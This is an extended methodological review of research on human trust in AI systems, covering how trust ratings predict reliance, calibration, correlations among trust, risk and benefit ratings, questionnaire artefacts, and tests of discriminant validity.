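Agreement of 70% suggests that the dermatologists relied heavily on the AI. But in 95% of the cases where they ended up agreeing with its correct advice, they had been right before they saw it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rarely changed their minds. (Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so some of these cases were uncertain rather than mistaken.)

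Many studies also report over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. By the usual definition, a person who gives the same wrong answer before and after wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, even though the advice didn't change their answer. Two other measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, avoid this problem by leaving out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong.

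### How strongly trust ratings predict behaviour

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average. More recent experiments with AI have mostly had similar results.

In the TAIGHA study, Kopka and colleagues recorded whether people switched when the AI's advice differed from their first decision about a patient. Switching correlated at 0.37 with the TAIGHA trust score, so the two shared 14% of their variance. Plausible values for the true correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 (95% confidence interval). The width of this interval implies that the calculation included only about 150 of the 385 participants, those who had first disagreed with the AI.

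The correlation with switching was 0.26 for the Jian scale, −0.19 for TAIGHA's distrust score, and only 0.09 for a general readiness to trust technology. With so few people, TAIGHA's advantage over the Jian scale could be due to chance.

Küper and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Trust explained 5.8% of the variance in the dermatologists' weight of advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Trust may have mattered less because dermatologists could compare the AI's opinion with their own expert knowledge.

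Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the strongest relationship between ratings and behavior. They asked 162 Americans to check 15 answers that an AI had apparently extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, one against three relevant paragraphs, and one against an explanation written by a second AI. Trust in the AI that produced the answers, measured with the S-TIAS, correlated at 0.57 with the share of answers people accepted.

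Two features of this study make a high correlation likely. First, the group with AI explanations had both the highest trust and the highest acceptance, which strengthens the correlation across all participants. Judging from the group averages, the correlation among people who had the same kind of help was about 0.5. Second, accepting an answer meant judging it correct, and participants rated the AI's reliability after making 15 such judgements. Someone who has just marked 14 of 15 answers as correct will naturally call the AI reliable. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance may have led to trust, as well as trust to acceptance.

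The TAIGHA study has the same timing problem, because people rated their trust after making their final decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) handles timing better because it compares the trust users report after each decision with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next one.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a result that is hard to interpret. Trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 overall, but at −0.17 to −0.35 within three separate conditions. Both can be true only if the conditions differed greatly in trust and in agreement, so the study adds little evidence that trust predicts reliance.

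Ratings match behaviour better when comparing systems than when comparing people who use the same system. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rated an AI assistant with a perfect record at 5.4 out of 7 for reliability and one that had been right half the time at 4.3. They adopted the first assistant's final answer 90% of the time and the second's 55% of the time. But trust ratings may change much more than use does. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

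### Why trust predicts intentions better than actions

Trust is much more closely related to what people say they would do. In their first two studies, McGrath and colleagues predicted people's intention to use a system from their age, gender, education, general readiness to trust and Jian score, and from whether the story they had read described a good or a bad system. Together, these factors explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions for every system.

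Trust accounts for only part of that 70%. In the third study, adding the Jian score after all the other predictors raised the explained variance by 27 percentage points. This is a cautious estimate, because the analysis had already credited system quality with any variance it shares with trust. It is still well above the 6% that trust explained among the dermatologists and the 14% in the TAIGHA study.

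Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. People rated one intention item, "I would follow the system's recommendation", on a 7-point scale just after rating how far they could trust the system. The two questions are similar, and people like to be consistent, so someone who has just chosen 6 for trust is unlikely to choose 2 for following the advice. This is an example of common method variance, correlation that comes from how researchers collect answers.

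But the studies also differ in other ways. McGrath and colleagues compared good systems with bad ones, which increases the spread of both trust and intentions and so strengthens the correlation, while everyone in the TAIGHA study received advice from the same AI model. Readers of a short story about a phone assistant also have little knowledge to weigh against its advice. The dermatologists had a picture of the lesion and an average of 15 years' experience.

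Behaviour can be a noisy measure too, especially when it is a single decision, as in the TAIGHA study. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the dermatologists' results, because each dermatologist made 24 decisions. If trust explained 70% of the variance in intention, the correlation between the two would be about 0.84. For random error alone to reduce this to 0.24, more than 90% of the variance in the dermatologists' average weight of advice would have to be noise.

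None of these studies measured both intentions and behaviour in the same people, so they cannot show how much of the 70% comes from asking similar questions together. A researcher could find out by measuring trust and intention in one session and offering the same people real advice in another. McGrath and colleagues also call for tests of actual behaviour. Until such tests are done, a study that measures only trust and intention is weak evidence that raising trust would change how people use a system.

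### Calibration

To judge calibration, researchers have to compare trust or reliance with the system's performance. Higher ratings do not necessarily lead to better decisions, and they did not in the study by Salehi and colleagues.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 70% of the AI's answers were correct, so a well-calibrated group should accept about 70% of them. People given the full article accepted 71.5%, and people given three paragraphs accepted 64.7%. People given an AI explanation relied on the AI too much, accepting 86.5% of its answers.

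It also matters which answers people accept, not just how many. If 70% of the answers are correct, someone who accepted 70% at random would match the overall rate exactly and still misjudge 42% of the answers. The averages that Irons and colleagues report imply that people with AI explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with roughly 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with three paragraphs. The three groups' overall accuracy was similar (81% to 86%) because the group with AI explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers.

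Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct their own mistakes when it was right, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when it was wrong. More trust does not make people better at telling good advice from bad, so whether more trust helps depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong, and how often the AI is wrong when the person is right.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment in which 418 British adults saw an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions and rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100. The researchers defined calibration as the distance between these ratings and various measures of the AI's performance, such as the percentage of predictions it got right. A trust rating of 70 does not mean that a person expects 70% of the predictions to be right, so the participants' separate estimates of accuracy are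 easier to compare with actual accuracy.

Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the AI performed differently on each set. The set explained about 6% of the variance in trust ratings, but 31% of the variance in how far those ratings were from the AI's actual performance. The researchers take the 31% as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But if everyone had given every prediction a 70, the distance would still have varied between sets, because the AI's performance did. The small effect on the ratings themselves, 6%, is better evidence of what people noticed.

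The experiment found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because participants did not learn which predictions were right. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and a previously unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Outside experiments, feedback often comes late or not at all. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that for personal and moral advice, there may be no single correct answer to compare trust against.

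### Why measure attitudes at all?

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that behavioural measures are not well suited to capturing an attitude such as trust, although researchers interested only in reliance could record behaviour without a questionnaire. Chat records have the same limitation. They show what users write next but reveal little about what users believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

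The ratings from the students with the unreliable assistant show that they knew it was often wrong and did not want to depend on it, although their behaviour on the last question might suggest that they had learned nothing from its four mistakes. Researchers need to measure behaviour to predict errors, but they also need ratings to tell whether people recognise a bad system.

Attitudes also matter when people have no choice about using a system. If an airport requires its officers to use Facewise, its records will show that all of them use it, even if half consider it unsafe. The airport would have to ask the officers to find out what they think of it.

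## How closely do the four ratings move together, and why?

Trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit are moderately correlated in most recent studies. In a few, trust and perceived risk are almost unrelated or rise together.

### Correlations in studies from 2025 and 2026

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and employees of a German university. The 116 who used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot rated each on trust, usefulness and privacy concerns. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey about AI in general, with risk items ranging from personal harm to human extinction.

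Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. They measured cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence) separately from affective trust (in its warmth and goodwill), and asked how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, described two cleaning robots and two smart cars to British adults and to Arab adults from the Gulf states. One robot and one car worked largely on their own. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used a Chinese household survey that covered people's general readiness to trust automated technology and their views on AI.

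| Study | Sample and system | Trust and risk | Trust and benefit | Risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannig and colleagues | 116 Germans, university chatbot | −0.48 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Hannig and colleagues | The same 116, ChatGPT | −0.35 | 0.56 | −0.19 |
| Bullock and colleagues | 1,099 Americans, AI in general | −0.43 | – | – |
| Reani and colleagues | 1,256 people, mostly Americans, financial adviser | −0.12 (cognitive), 0.08 (affective) | – | – |
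| Rahman and colleagues | 316 Britons, robots and cars | – | – | −0.23 to −0.56 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 323 Gulf Arabs, robots and cars | – | – | −0.11 to −0.33 |
| *Beyond Risk Reduction* | 6,617 Chinese adults, AI in general | Positive for three of four parts of trust | Up to 0.41 | – |

The correlation between risk and benefit ratings varies a lot even within one study. It was −0.56 (31% shared variance) when Britons rated the cleaning robot that works on its own, but only −0.11 (about 1%) and not statistically significant when Arab participants rated the robot that needs human control.

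Random error makes some of the correlations too low. For example, alpha for trust in the German university's chatbot was only 0.59. Correcting for the unreliability of both scores would raise the correlation between trust and usefulness from 0.46 to about 0.65.

None of these studies measured message credibility. The closest measure was a scale in the German study of how much false or invented content people noticed in the chatbots' answers. It correlated with trust at −0.36 for the university's chatbot and −0.23 for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, its correlation with usefulness was 0.02, so people who noticed many errors found the program about as useful, on average, as people who noticed few.

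The correlations for the financial adviser are weak, probably because the trust items were about the adviser and the risk item was about the investment. A client can trust a broker completely and still think the shares the broker recommends are risky. Risk in this sense is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition.

The Chinese survey is harder to explain. People who were readier to trust automated technology saw more benefit in AI but also slightly more risk, except on the measure of benevolence, the belief that automated systems mean well. People who saw more risk were also a little more willing to accept AI (0.11). *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this "vigilant trust" and argues that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it, and so notice both its advantages and its dangers. In support of this, people who knew more about AI reported both more benefit and more risk. But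 a habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks would produce the same pattern.

### Comparing people and comparing topics

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do or be in the next ten years, such as diagnosing illness, driving cars or being humorous. Each person rated a random 15 of these for risk, usefulness and overall value.

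Brauner (2024), in *Mapping acceptance*, explains that researchers can average such data in two ways. They can average each person's ratings over all topics and compare people, or average each topic's ratings over all people and compare topics. The two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with ratings from 1 to 6:

| | Diagnosis: risk | Diagnosis: benefit | Jokes: risk | Jokes: benefit |
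|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Pessimist | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The optimist averages 2.5 for risk and 4.5 for benefit, and the pessimist averages the reverse, so across people more perceived risk goes with less perceived benefit. This pattern depends on how optimistic each person is about AI. Across topics, more risk goes with more benefit, since diagnosis averages 5 on both ratings and jokes average 2 on both. That depends on what the public thinks of each use.

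In the German survey both correlations were negative, at −0.64 across people and −0.52 across topics. Rating habits, such as choosing high numbers for everything, can't explain the correlation across topics. They affect comparisons between people, but have little effect on comparisons between topics, because each topic's average comes from about 230 randomly assigned people with roughly the same mix of habits.

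Neither figure is comparable with a correlation from a study of one system such as Facewise. Averaging 15 ratings per person removes much of the random error, along with whatever a person thinks about one particular use of AI. The correlation between single ratings of risk and benefit is usually weaker than −0.64, as the figures from Rahman and colleagues show.

### A general feeling about the system

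People judge beneficial technologies to be less risky, although one might expect risk and benefit to go together in the real world because technologies that are both dangerous and useless rarely survive. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) concluded that both judgements depend on whether a person generally likes or dislikes the technology. Psychologists call this use of a feeling as a shortcut the affect heuristic. It is a type of halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities.

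An officer who dislikes Facewise may never have thought about its risks before seeing the questionnaire. Basing the risk rating on that dislike is easier than working out how often the program might accept an impostor. If the officer also relies on the dislike to rate trust, benefit and credibility, all four ratings will reflect the same feeling.

The best evidence comes from experiments by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People read about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Some texts described only the benefit, as high or low, and others only the risk. People who read that the benefit was high tended to judge the risk lower, although the text had not mentioned risk. Information about risk changed judgements of benefit in a similar way. In another experiment, the negative relationship between judged risk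 and judged benefit became stronger when people had to answer quickly, which makes sense if they rely on feelings when they have no time to think.

These experiments are more convincing than correlations, because the researchers decided what each person read. But readers may have based their ratings on reasoning instead of a feeling. For example, someone who learns that a technology is very useful may reason that governments and companies have had good cause to make it safe.

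The German survey allows a rough check of whether the perceived risk and benefit of AI are related only because both express a person's general opinion. If so, their correlation should equal the product of their separate correlations with that opinion. Across people, overall value correlated at −0.75 with risk and 0.87 with benefit, giving a product of −0.65, almost exactly the observed −0.64. A general feeling would produce this result, but so could people judging risk and benefit first and then weighing them to reach an overall verdict. Across topics, the product is −0.72 but the observed correlation is only −0.52, so people's views of a particular use of AI reflect more than a single feeling of like or dislike.

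If a single feeling drove both ratings, the groups that see more risk should also see less benefit, but survey results are mixed. In the German survey, older people saw more risk and less benefit, while people at ease with technology saw less risk and more benefit. But in *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about health chatbots, different characteristics stood out for each rating. Perceived benefit was higher among people who had used chatbots and those who trusted institutions, while perceived risk was higher among educated and left-leaning people.

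*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found a similar separation for mental health support. People who rated one benefit highly tended to rate the others highly too, and the same was true of barriers to use. The correlations between benefits and barriers were weaker or negative. A general feeling may explain part of these results, but if it explained all of them, benefits would correlate as strongly with barriers as they do with each other, but negatively.

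### Trust and risk as cause and effect

The ratings may also correlate because one judgement leads to another. Most people cannot inspect a face-matching program, so they may judge its dangers by how much they trust it. Greater trust would then lower perceived risk.

Reani and colleagues randomly gave the financial adviser in their study a human photo or a picture of a computer, a human name or a code, and a friendly or a mechanical style. They expected a more human adviser to earn more trust, and this trust to make its recommendation seem less risky. The designs slightly changed how human the adviser seemed but did not measurably change either kind of trust.

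The conclusion that trust lowers perceived risk rests on correlations between ratings people gave after the conversation. Reani and colleagues found in a regression that people with more cognitive trust saw less risk, holding perceived humanness and other factors constant. This could be because trust lowers perceived risk, because perceived risk lowers trust, or because another opinion affects both. Randomly choosing the adviser's photo does not help decide between these explanations if the photo has no effect on trust.

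In *Trust, Perceived Risk, and Attitudes Toward Food Technologies* (2002), Eiser, Miles and Frewer questioned whether trust determines what people think of a technology. People may instead decide whether they are for or against it and then trust whoever agrees with them. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Poortinga and Pidgeon used three sets of British data on genetically modified food to compare whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. They concluded that trust in regulators was more an expression of accepting the food than a reason for it. General feeling accounted for much of what trust, risk, benefit and acceptance had in common.

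The figures from Bullock and colleagues permit a similar calculation for AI. Trust in AI technologies correlated with perceived risk at −0.43. Support for slowing down AI development correlated with risk at 0.60 and with trust at −0.46. Among people with the same level of support for a slowdown, these figures imply a correlation between trust and risk of about −0.22, roughly half the original. The correlation should shrink like this if trust and perceived risk both partly express being for or against AI, but it would also shrink if they were separate reasons for wanting a slowdown. Poortinga and Pidgeon's conclusion has the same weakness, since their surveys also measured everything at once.

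A person who has used an AI system for months may have seen it make errors, while someone with an opinion about food regulators may have no such direct experience. Seeing errors can change trust and perceived risk directly, without depending on a general view of AI. The idea that acceptance produces trust is therefore most plausible for surveys about AI in general, and less so for a study in which officers have just watched Facewise succeed or fail on dozens of photographs.

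### Correlation created by the questionnaire

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, a 2003 review by Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, describes many sources of common method variance, such as collecting all the answers at the same time and in the same format. A 2024 review by Podsakoff and colleagues is subtitled "It's Bad, It's Complex, It's Widespread, and It's Not Easy to Fix".

People's wish to give consistent answers strengthens the positive correlation between trust and benefit and the negative one between trust and risk, as a general feeling would. The same wish may also bring ratings of trust and intention closer together.

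A habit of agreeing with most statements or choosing high numbers, by contrast, shifts all the correlations in a positive direction. Suppose trust really correlates at 0.5 with benefit and at −0.5 with risk, and the habit accounts for 20% of the variance in every rating. The observed correlations would then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 for benefit and 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.2 for risk, which overstates the first and understates the second by more than half.

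This may have happened in the Chinese survey, where people rated trust, benefit and risk on similar seven-point scales. One item stated that automated systems are competent, and another expressed wariness of them. The correlation between the two was only 0.13 after the wariness item was reverse-scored. Some people may have agreed with both statements out of habit, but it is also reasonable to think a machine is competent and still be wary of it.

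A habit of agreeing is a less convincing explanation for the weak correlations among the Arab participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues. They rated both the risks and the benefits of the cleaning robots higher than the British participants did, as such a habit would predict, but they rated the benefits of the smart cars higher and the risks lower.

Careless respondents can push correlations in either direction. People who choose the same number for every item make trust and risk look positively related. People who click at random average near the middle of every scale. If attentive people rate trust at about 6 and risk at about 2, adding random clickers who average 4 on both creates a negative correlation that doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. Reani and colleagues removed 174 of 1,430 participants after attention checks, and Brauner and colleagues removed almost a fifth of theirs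 for incomplete, inattentive or very fast answers. If someone used a language model to fill in the survey for money, it would easily pass a check such as "please select 'rather agree'". Its answers would probably also be more consistent than a person's, and so more strongly correlated.

Researchers often use Harman's single-factor test to try to rule out problems caused by how answers were collected. The test calculates how much of the variance in all the items one factor or component can explain. If the share is below 50%, they conclude that the collection method is not a serious concern. The share was 37% for Bullock and colleagues and 21.5% in *Beyond Risk Reduction*.

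The test is too easy to pass. If a questionnaire had 20 items on unrelated subjects, and a habit of answering gave every pair a correlation of 0.4, one component would explain (1 + 19 × 0.4) / 20, or 43%, of the variance. The questionnaire would pass even though the habit alone produced every correlation. Bullock and colleagues admit that the test is not conclusive, and say they use it because it is customary in their field.

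### Items that ask nearly the same thing

*The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust* (Choudhury and Shamszare, 2024) measured trust among 607 American ChatGPT users. One of its seven trust items is "ChatGPT is trustworthy in the sense that it is dependable and credible". Others cover reliable information, honesty and not causing harm. These items overlap with separate measures of credibility and risk, just as the Jian item on harmful outcomes overlaps with risk. A shorter trust scale in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also tends to overlap with other measures, since two of its four items describe chatbots as "reliable" and "dependable".

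Item overlap matters more in short scales. Two scores that each average three items, with one item shared and nothing else in common, will correlate at 0.33. If one of the scores instead averages 12 items, the correlation falls to 0.17. Near-synonyms have a smaller effect than identical items, but two scales may share several of them.

In the ChatGPT survey, expecting the program to perform well was by far the best predictor of trusting it. One expectation item was that ChatGPT helps the user make "informed and timely decisions", and one trust item was that it is competent in providing the information the user needs. These items are hard to tell apart, so it is unclear how much we can learn from the result about where trust comes from.

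In the American survey, Bullock and colleagues asked how far people trusted governments as one part of AI systems, and the answers correlated at 0.62 with trust in AI technologies. When they averaged this item with two others on whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation fell to 0.39. The shared word "trust" may have led people to answer the questions about governments and technologies alike, but the correlation may also have fallen because having power is different from deserving trust.

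Brauner mentions a more general result by Gefen and Larsen (2017) on the technology acceptance model, which predicts people's use of a technology from how useful and easy to use they find it. Gefen and Larsen reproduced a large part of the model's results without any respondents by analysing how often the words in its questionnaire occur together in ordinary texts, although people's answers improved the predictions.

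Researchers should not remove every overlap, however. Accurate output is one of the main reasons for trusting a system, so a trust scale with no items on performance would leave out something important. Shared wording cannot explain the correlations between risk and usefulness in the German survey, because the two ratings used different words. That survey's rating of social harm is a better example of overlap. It correlated with risk at 0.93, and Brauner and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

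### Good and bad systems in one dataset

Pooling people who saw a good system with people who saw a bad one strengthened the relationship between trust and distrust in the data from Scharowski and colleagues. It can even create a correlation from nothing, as with these eight invented people, four for each system:

| System | Trust | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 5, 7 |
| Bad | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |

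Among the four people who saw the good system, trust and credibility are unrelated. Someone who rates trust at 5 is as likely to rate credibility at 7 as at 5. The same is true of the four who saw the bad system. Among all eight people, the correlation is 0.8, but only because both ratings average 6 for the good system and 2 for the bad one.

Real data seldom show such an extreme effect. In the German university study, the same people trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT (3.60 against 3.08 out of 5) and had far fewer privacy concerns about it (2.38 against 3.61). The correlations between trust and privacy concerns were −0.48 and −0.35 for the two chatbots separately. The published averages and standard deviations imply that pooling the ratings would give a stronger correlation, about −0.51. Pooling would not strengthen the correlation between trust and usefulness, because people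 found the two chatbots equally useful. The pooled value would be about 0.49, compared with 0.46 and 0.56 separately.

Pooling ratings of different systems inflates a correlation only if the systems differ on both ratings. They nearly always do in experiments that compare a competent system with an incompetent one. Systems can also differ on several ratings when researchers haven't designed them to. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared ordinary traffic cameras with two kinds of AI surveillance, one of which publicly shamed offenders. Overall, people considered the AI versions riskier, less capable, less transparent and less acceptable.

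A pooled correlation still describes differences between the systems. A university choosing between two chatbots would want to know if people trust one more and worry less about it. But the pooled correlation is not evidence that individuals who trust a given chatbot more also worry less about it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Pooling is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can calculate the correlations separately for each system without collecting new data. Overlapping items are nearly as easy to check. Independent judges can sort the items by what they seem to measure, and researchers can then drop those that fit two constructs. Shorter scales are less reliable, so a fair comparison uses an equally short scale that keeps the overlapping items.

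To find out how much of the correlation comes from the questionnaire itself, researchers can randomly assign some people to rate trust and risk on one page and others to rate them a few days apart, in different formats. A weaker correlation in the second group would suggest that a passing mood or an effort to answer consistently had raised the correlation in the first. This comparison would not detect a stable habit of choosing high numbers, because the habit would affect both ratings in either group. Using equal numbers of items that express high and low risk deals with that habit better, since agreeing with all of them cancels out.

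| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| General feeling | Information about benefit alone lowers perceived risk |
| Trust lowers perceived risk | A change in trust comes before a change in perceived risk, and not the reverse |
| Acceptance produces trust | People accept the system first and trust it more afterwards |
| Consistent answers | The correlation is weaker when people give the ratings days apart |
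| Habit of agreeing | Trust and risk are less negatively related when all items have the same direction |
| Overlapping items | The correlation falls when the researcher removes them |
| Pooling | The correlation falls within each system |

A general feeling and a wish to be consistent are especially hard to separate, because both make people's answers agree. One solution is to ask each person only one question. Suppose that half of a group of officers read that Facewise shortens queues, which implies nothing about its mistakes. Each officer then rates either its risk or its benefit. If those who read about queues judge the program less risky than the other officers do, they can't be trying to match an earlier answer, because they haven't given one. The researcher can't calculate the correlation between the two ratings from these answers, but can learn why it exists.

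Testing whether trust lowers perceived risk is harder. The researcher has to change trust without telling people anything about risk, but almost everything that makes a program seem more trustworthy, such as a better record or a more careful developer, is also a good reason to think it less risky. Repeated ratings over weeks of use would at least show which of the two changes first.

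## Do the ratings measure different things or one general attitude?

An officer who trusts Facewise and finds it credible, beneficial and safe may have made four separate judgements that happen to agree, or may have one favourable attitude that the questionnaire measures four times.

The four ratings would often correlate even if people judged each quality separately and carefully. A program that rarely makes mistakes gives people good reason to trust it, believe its output, expect benefits and see little risk. Officers who use the same program can notice different mistakes, and one who spots three bad matches has reason to rate it less favourably on all four qualities than one who spots none. People also distinguish between qualities that sound alike. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant, perceived ability correlated at only 0.65 with perceived intelligence,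 even after correction for random error.

But people may not make every distinction that researchers do. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. Separate items asked whether the AI understands feelings, whether it shares them and whether it seems human, but the answers formed a single factor. The researchers concluded that users have one overall impression of how human the system is. Similarly, officers may not distinguish between trusting Facewise and believing its results.

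Two measures, such as ratings of trust and credibility, have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022, *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*). How low is low enough is a matter of judgement, and researchers have proposed several tests for deciding.

### Campbell and Fiske's comparisons

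Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other things. Two trust scales, for example, should correlate more with each other than with a credibility scale. Their classic example of this failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its section on sense of humour correlated at about 0.3 with its sections on remembering faces and recognising mental states, but at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test.

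Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure each construct by at least two methods, because two questionnaires in the same format share habits of answering as well as content. Suppose officers fill in questionnaires on trust and credibility, and an interviewer who has not seen their answers rates them on both. The correlations might look like this:

| | Trust questionnaire | Credibility questionnaire |
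|---|---|---|
| Credibility questionnaire | 0.70 | – |
| Trust interview | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Credibility interview | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The two measures of trust correlate at 0.55 and the two measures of credibility at 0.50, so each pair seems to have something in common. Measures that differ in both construct and method correlate less, at 0.30 and 0.28. But the trust and credibility questionnaires correlate at 0.70, so sharing a format raised the correlation more than sharing a construct did. With three or more constructs, researchers can also check whether the same ones correlate most strongly under every method.

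Campbell and Fiske thought that most research on differences between people had this problem with shared formats. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Without the word-association test, someone might have concluded from the 0.74 that courteous children tend to be honest.

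Researchers rarely measure a construct by more than one method. Rönkkö and Cho found 105 studies in three journals of organisational research that tested discriminant validity, and at most three of them used several methods. The more common tests need only one questionnaire, filled in once. They can correct for random error but not for whatever the shared format adds to the correlations.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

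Because random error weakens correlations, researchers estimate the correlation between the constructs themselves by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If trust and credibility scores correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the result is

0.72 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85.

The shared variance rises from 52% to 72%.

The correction depends on good estimates of reliability. If the credibility score had a reliability of 0.55, the corrected correlation would be 1.02, which is impossible. When risk is measured with a single question, researchers can usually only try a range of plausible reliabilities.

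Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 146 people, the number in Salehi and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.63 to 0.79. After the same correction as in the first example, it runs from 0.74 to 0.93, so the constructs could be clearly different or nearly identical.

Correcting for random error can make the effect of a shared format look stronger. In the schoolchildren example, the correction raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from 0.74 to 0.91. The word-association test had a very low reliability (0.28), but the correction raises its correlation with rated courtesy only from 0.13 to 0.27.

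### Two rules that can disagree

Under the Fornell and Larcker criterion, a factor should share more variance with its own items than with any other factor. The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of the squared loadings of a factor's items. Three credibility items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an AVE of (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.65. The square root of this, 0.80, and the square root of the AVE for trust must both be higher than the correlation between the credibility and trust factors. If the factors correlate at 0.85, they don't meet the criterion.

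The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares the correlations between items directly. Suppose trust items correlate with credibility items at 0.63 on average, with each other at 0.81, and credibility items with each other at 0.64. Then

HTMT = 0.63 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.875.

The ratio estimates the correlation between the constructs, so a value near 1 means that the scales do not distinguish between them. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of software developers' trust in generative AI, gives the usual cut-off of 0.90 and a stricter one of 0.85. The ratio in the example falls between the two, so it passes only the usual cut-off. HTMT can be biased when some items reflect their construct much better than others, as on the Jian scale. *HTMT2 an improved criterion for assessing discriminant validity* proposes a version that reduces this bias, but it requires all the items to correlate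 positively, so risk items need to be reverse-scored first.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 students at an American university for *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026). The table compares their results for trust and usefulness with Amat-Lefort and colleagues' results for trust and benefits.

| | Square roots of AVE | HTMT | Fornell and Larcker | HTMT cut-offs |
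|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and Motamedi | 0.90 and 0.88 | 0.904 | Passes | Fails both |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 0.78 and 0.71 | 0.80 | Would probably fail | Passes both |

Pitts and Motamedi compared the square roots with a correlation of 0.827, calculated from scores that contained random error. Their figures imply reliabilities of about 0.92 and 0.91, and using these to correct for the error raises the correlation to 0.90, the same as HTMT. Amat-Lefort and colleagues reported only HTMT, which was 0.80. If this is a good estimate of the correlation between their factors, that correlation is higher than both square roots. They also dropped one item about benefits and one about bias to improve discriminant validity, so the original items might have given a higher HTMT.

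HTMT is the better test here, because the Fornell and Larcker criterion is easier to meet when a scale's items are nearly synonyms. The S-TIAS items correlate at about 0.92, so the square root of the scale's AVE would be about 0.96. The scale would meet its half of the criterion even against a construct that correlated with trust at 0.95.

HTMT's fixed cut-offs have their own weakness, since values of 0.84 and 0.86 lead to opposite conclusions although they hardly differ. Rönkkö and Cho found that every study they reviewed treated discriminant validity as a yes-or-no matter. One of the two techniques they recommend uses the confidence interval of the correlation between the factors. For the students, the confidence interval for HTMT ran from 0.85 to 0.95, so trust and usefulness were very closely related, but how closely is uncertain. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty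 by requiring an HTMT below 0.85 and the upper end of its confidence interval below 0.90. It set these limits in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a cut-off that their data happen to pass.

### One factor or several

Researchers can also compare a model in which one factor explains all the answers with a model that has a separate factor for each construct. The one-factor model is the separate-factor model with every correlation between factors fixed at 1 (or −1 between risk and the others), so it cannot fit better. Researchers therefore need to judge how much worse it fits.

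*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, found an HTMT of 0.871 between trust and how human the AI seemed. Fixing the correlation between these two factors at 1 made the model fit the data significantly worse. This is good evidence that the two are not identical, but they could still be strongly correlated, because in a large enough sample even a correlation of 0.98 differs significantly from 1.

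Items that belong to two constructs, such as the Jian item on harmful outcomes, cause another problem. If a model assigns that item only to trust, it can account for the item's relationship with the risk items only by estimating a stronger correlation between the trust and risk factors. Rönkkö and Cho warn that such models can overstate correlations between factors.

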